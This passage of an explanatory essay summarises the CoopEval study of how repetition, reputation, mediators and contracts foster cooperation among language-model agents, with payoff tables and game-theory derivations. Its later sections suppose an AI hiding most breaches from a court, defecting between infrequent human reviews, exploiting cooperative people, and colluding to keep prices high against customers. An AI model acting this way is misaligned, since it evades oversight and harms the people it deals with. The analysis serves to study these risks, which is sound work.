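All four institutions share a theoretical guarantee. Write uᵢ(s*) for player i's payoff in an equilibrium s* of the original game, such as mutual defection, and uᵢ(a) for the same player's payoff in some other outcome a. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if

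uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s*) for every player i,

then each institution has an equilibrium in which the players get the payoffs of a. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough, and the full reputation result needs the more detailed records. The proofs all rest on the same threat, which is to return to s* if anyone breaks the arrangement.

The theorem does not rule out universal defection, which remains an equilibrium as in ordinary repeated games. It also applies to any outcome that improves on s* for everybody, however unequal. For example, a contract that had both sides cooperate and made a person give the AI 0.9 points would leave the AI with 2.9 and the person with 1.1, which is still more than the 1 the person could expect without a contract.

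### How well the institutions worked

In the table, 0 is the total payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the total when everyone cooperates. The single-game figures are calculated from the published average payoffs. The last column shows the average after a simulated process in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Institution | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
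|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, detailed record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average, mainly because they worked much better than the alternatives in the public goods game. The ranking of repetition and mediation is less certain, since their averages have margins of error of 0.14 and 0.08, respectively.

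The trust game scores need particularly careful interpretation because they measure only how often the first player invested. In that game, the first player decides whether to invest more with the second, and the second decides whether to share the returns. If the first player invests, the combined payoff is 20 whether the two get 10 each or the second keeps everything, so a model that always kept everything as second player would not lower the score.

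Reputation was the weakest institution, although in theory it can support full cooperation. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all models except Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round, before anybody had a record. Models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A person who joined a market of such models with a good record would gain little from that record.

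The detailed records seem to have made things worse, even though the theory requires them. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long records badly, which would fit *The Memory Curse*. Their own test supports this less clearly. Showing two rounds instead of three raised the prisoner's dilemma score from 0.36 to 0.54, but showing four also raised it slightly, to 0.41.

### Why selection helped cooperation

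Businesses will tend to drop agents that earn them little. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let each model's share grow or shrink with its payoff over 1,000 steps. They had to leave out reputation because players in that setup have no fixed partners.

Without an institution, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma always yields a higher payoff, so models that sometimes cooperated, such as GPT-4o, died out. The surviving models then had no cooperators left to exploit, so their payoffs fell too.

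Repetition changes the comparison. Suppose some agents use grim trigger and the others always defect. With a 0.8 chance of another round, two grim-trigger agents expect 10 points each and two defectors expect 5 each. When the two types meet, the defector expects 7 and the other agent 4. If x is the share of grim-trigger agents in the population, the average payoffs are

10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x for grim trigger,

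7x + 5(1 − x) = 5 + 2x for constant defection.

Grim trigger earns more when x is above one quarter, and its advantage grows as it spreads. Below one quarter, selection would eliminate cooperation. The improvement from 0.59 to 0.99 therefore depends on starting with enough models that returned cooperation.

A good mediator or contract removes this threshold because it makes delegating or cooperating the best choice, or at least as good as defecting, in any population.

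Cooperation rose in this simulation because models that were bad at it disappeared, not because any model changed its behaviour. People will not disappear from a market in the same way. Suppose some of an agent's partners are people who keep cooperating whatever it does. An agent that always defects would earn an average of 15 points from each of them, while one that cooperates would earn 10. Even if every other AI used grim trigger, always defecting would earn more than cooperating once such people made up more than three eighths of all partners. Selection would then favour agents that exploit people, so how people respond to being cheated affects how agents develop.

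### What weaker models could and could not manage

The weakest models had more trouble with mediators than with contracts. On the same scale, GPT-4o scored 0.24 under mediation and 0.45 under contracts, and Qwen3-30B scored 0.58 and 0.78. Both models often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Once a good contract was in force, their decision was easier, because cooperating gave them a higher payoff whatever the others did.

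Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts might be too complicated for less capable models, but their evidence comes from a fifth game, the stag hunt, where cooperating is already a player's best choice if the other player cooperates. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B each averaged about 3.5 out of a possible 5 points in this game with contracts, compared with 4.4 and 4.9, respectively, when the game was repeated.

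Weaker models also wrote worse proposals. In the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, GPT-4o's mediators often failed to make delegating worthwhile. But because the group voted on all the proposals, one good design was often enough for everyone. In 70 to 90 per cent of cases, with two exceptions, at least one proposal won every player's approval. A capable agent can therefore make cooperation possible for partners, possibly including people, who could not have designed the arrangement themselves.

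The partner still has to recognise a bad deal, and in *CoopEval* capable models did not always do so. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between repeats, so a few bad contracts may explain its low average. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

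### Who enforces a deal with a person

The software that ran *CoopEval* collected every payment and carried out every mediator's plan. The models mostly justified cooperation as benefiting themselves, so they would have less reason to cooperate if enforcement failed. The Cooperative AI Foundation observes that human societies rely on norms, laws and other institutions to prevent failures of cooperation, and that AI agents mostly lack equivalents.

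Suppose a person and an AI sign the contract above, but a court can establish a breach only some of the time. If the penalty is m points and the court collects it with probability q, a player who defects against a cooperator expects 3 − qm. Cooperating is at least as good when

qm ≥ 1.

With a penalty of 1.5 points, the court has to collect in at least two thirds of cases. If an AI could hide nine breaches in ten, the penalty would have to be at least 10 points, more than three times what a player can earn in a round. An AI also has no property to take, so its owner would have to pay. That gives the owner a reason to supervise the AI, which may be more useful than trying to deter it directly. Neither penalties nor owner liability would work against an AI strong enough to ignore the court.

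Speed creates a separate problem. Imagine a person who reviews an AI's conduct only once every n rounds, and stops cooperating for good if they find that it has defected. An AI that defects from the start gets 3 points in each of those n rounds and 1 point in each round after that. With δ as the chance of another round, its expected total is

3(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) + δⁿ/(1 − δ),

compared with 2/(1 − δ) for cooperating. Cooperating pays at least as well when δⁿ ≥ 1/2, meaning that the relationship is at least as likely as not to last until the next review.

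At δ = 0.8, the person has to check at least every three rounds. At δ = 0.999, they can wait about 690 rounds, but an agent that acts 1,000 times an hour completes those in about 40 minutes. People can check often enough if they expect a long relationship or have software do it. The calculation assumes that a review reveals every defection, but people may overlook a bad result, as those with the weaker agent in Anthropic's *Project Deal* seem to have done.

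Mediators can suit people better than contracts because people only have to decide once to delegate and don't have to monitor the other side. Tewolde and colleagues compare mediators to navigation systems that plan routes for the drivers who use them. People who delegate depend on the mediator, so it matters who runs it. An AI developer that owned the mediator would have a reason to favour its own agents.

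The employees in *Project Deal* honoured the agreements their agents had made, but strangers with more at stake would have more reason to back out. An agent might also be able to reassure a less capable partner without outside enforcement, for example by giving up options it could use against that partner. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the ability to address such a partner's distrust among the properties researchers should test.

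### Losses to people outside the deal

The theorem behind *CoopEval* requires an outcome that is better for every player, but it ignores the effects on anyone who is not a player. Two shops can use the same contract as before, with a penalty of 1.5 for whichever shop undercuts the other, to keep prices high at their customers' expense. If the customers were also players, high prices would not be better for every player, and the theorem would not apply to that outcome.

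Letting agents read each other's programs carries the same risk. Duclaux and colleagues model collusion between AI systems as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments with eight simple programs, cooperation generally rose as the programs learned more about each other. A regulator that wants agents to cooperate on safety but compete on price can't get both just by making them more transparent to one another.

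One solution would be to make the parties compensate anyone their contract harms. When shops contract to keep a price high, customers lose more than the shops gain, because some customers stop buying. If the shops had to cover that loss in full, the contract would not be worth signing. A contract that lets two self-driving cars share a narrow road would still be worth signing if it saved the cars more time than everyone else lost. To apply the rule, a court would have to know about the contract and estimate the harm. Both are harder when agents make thousands of small agreements a day, or when they keep prices high without any written agreement.
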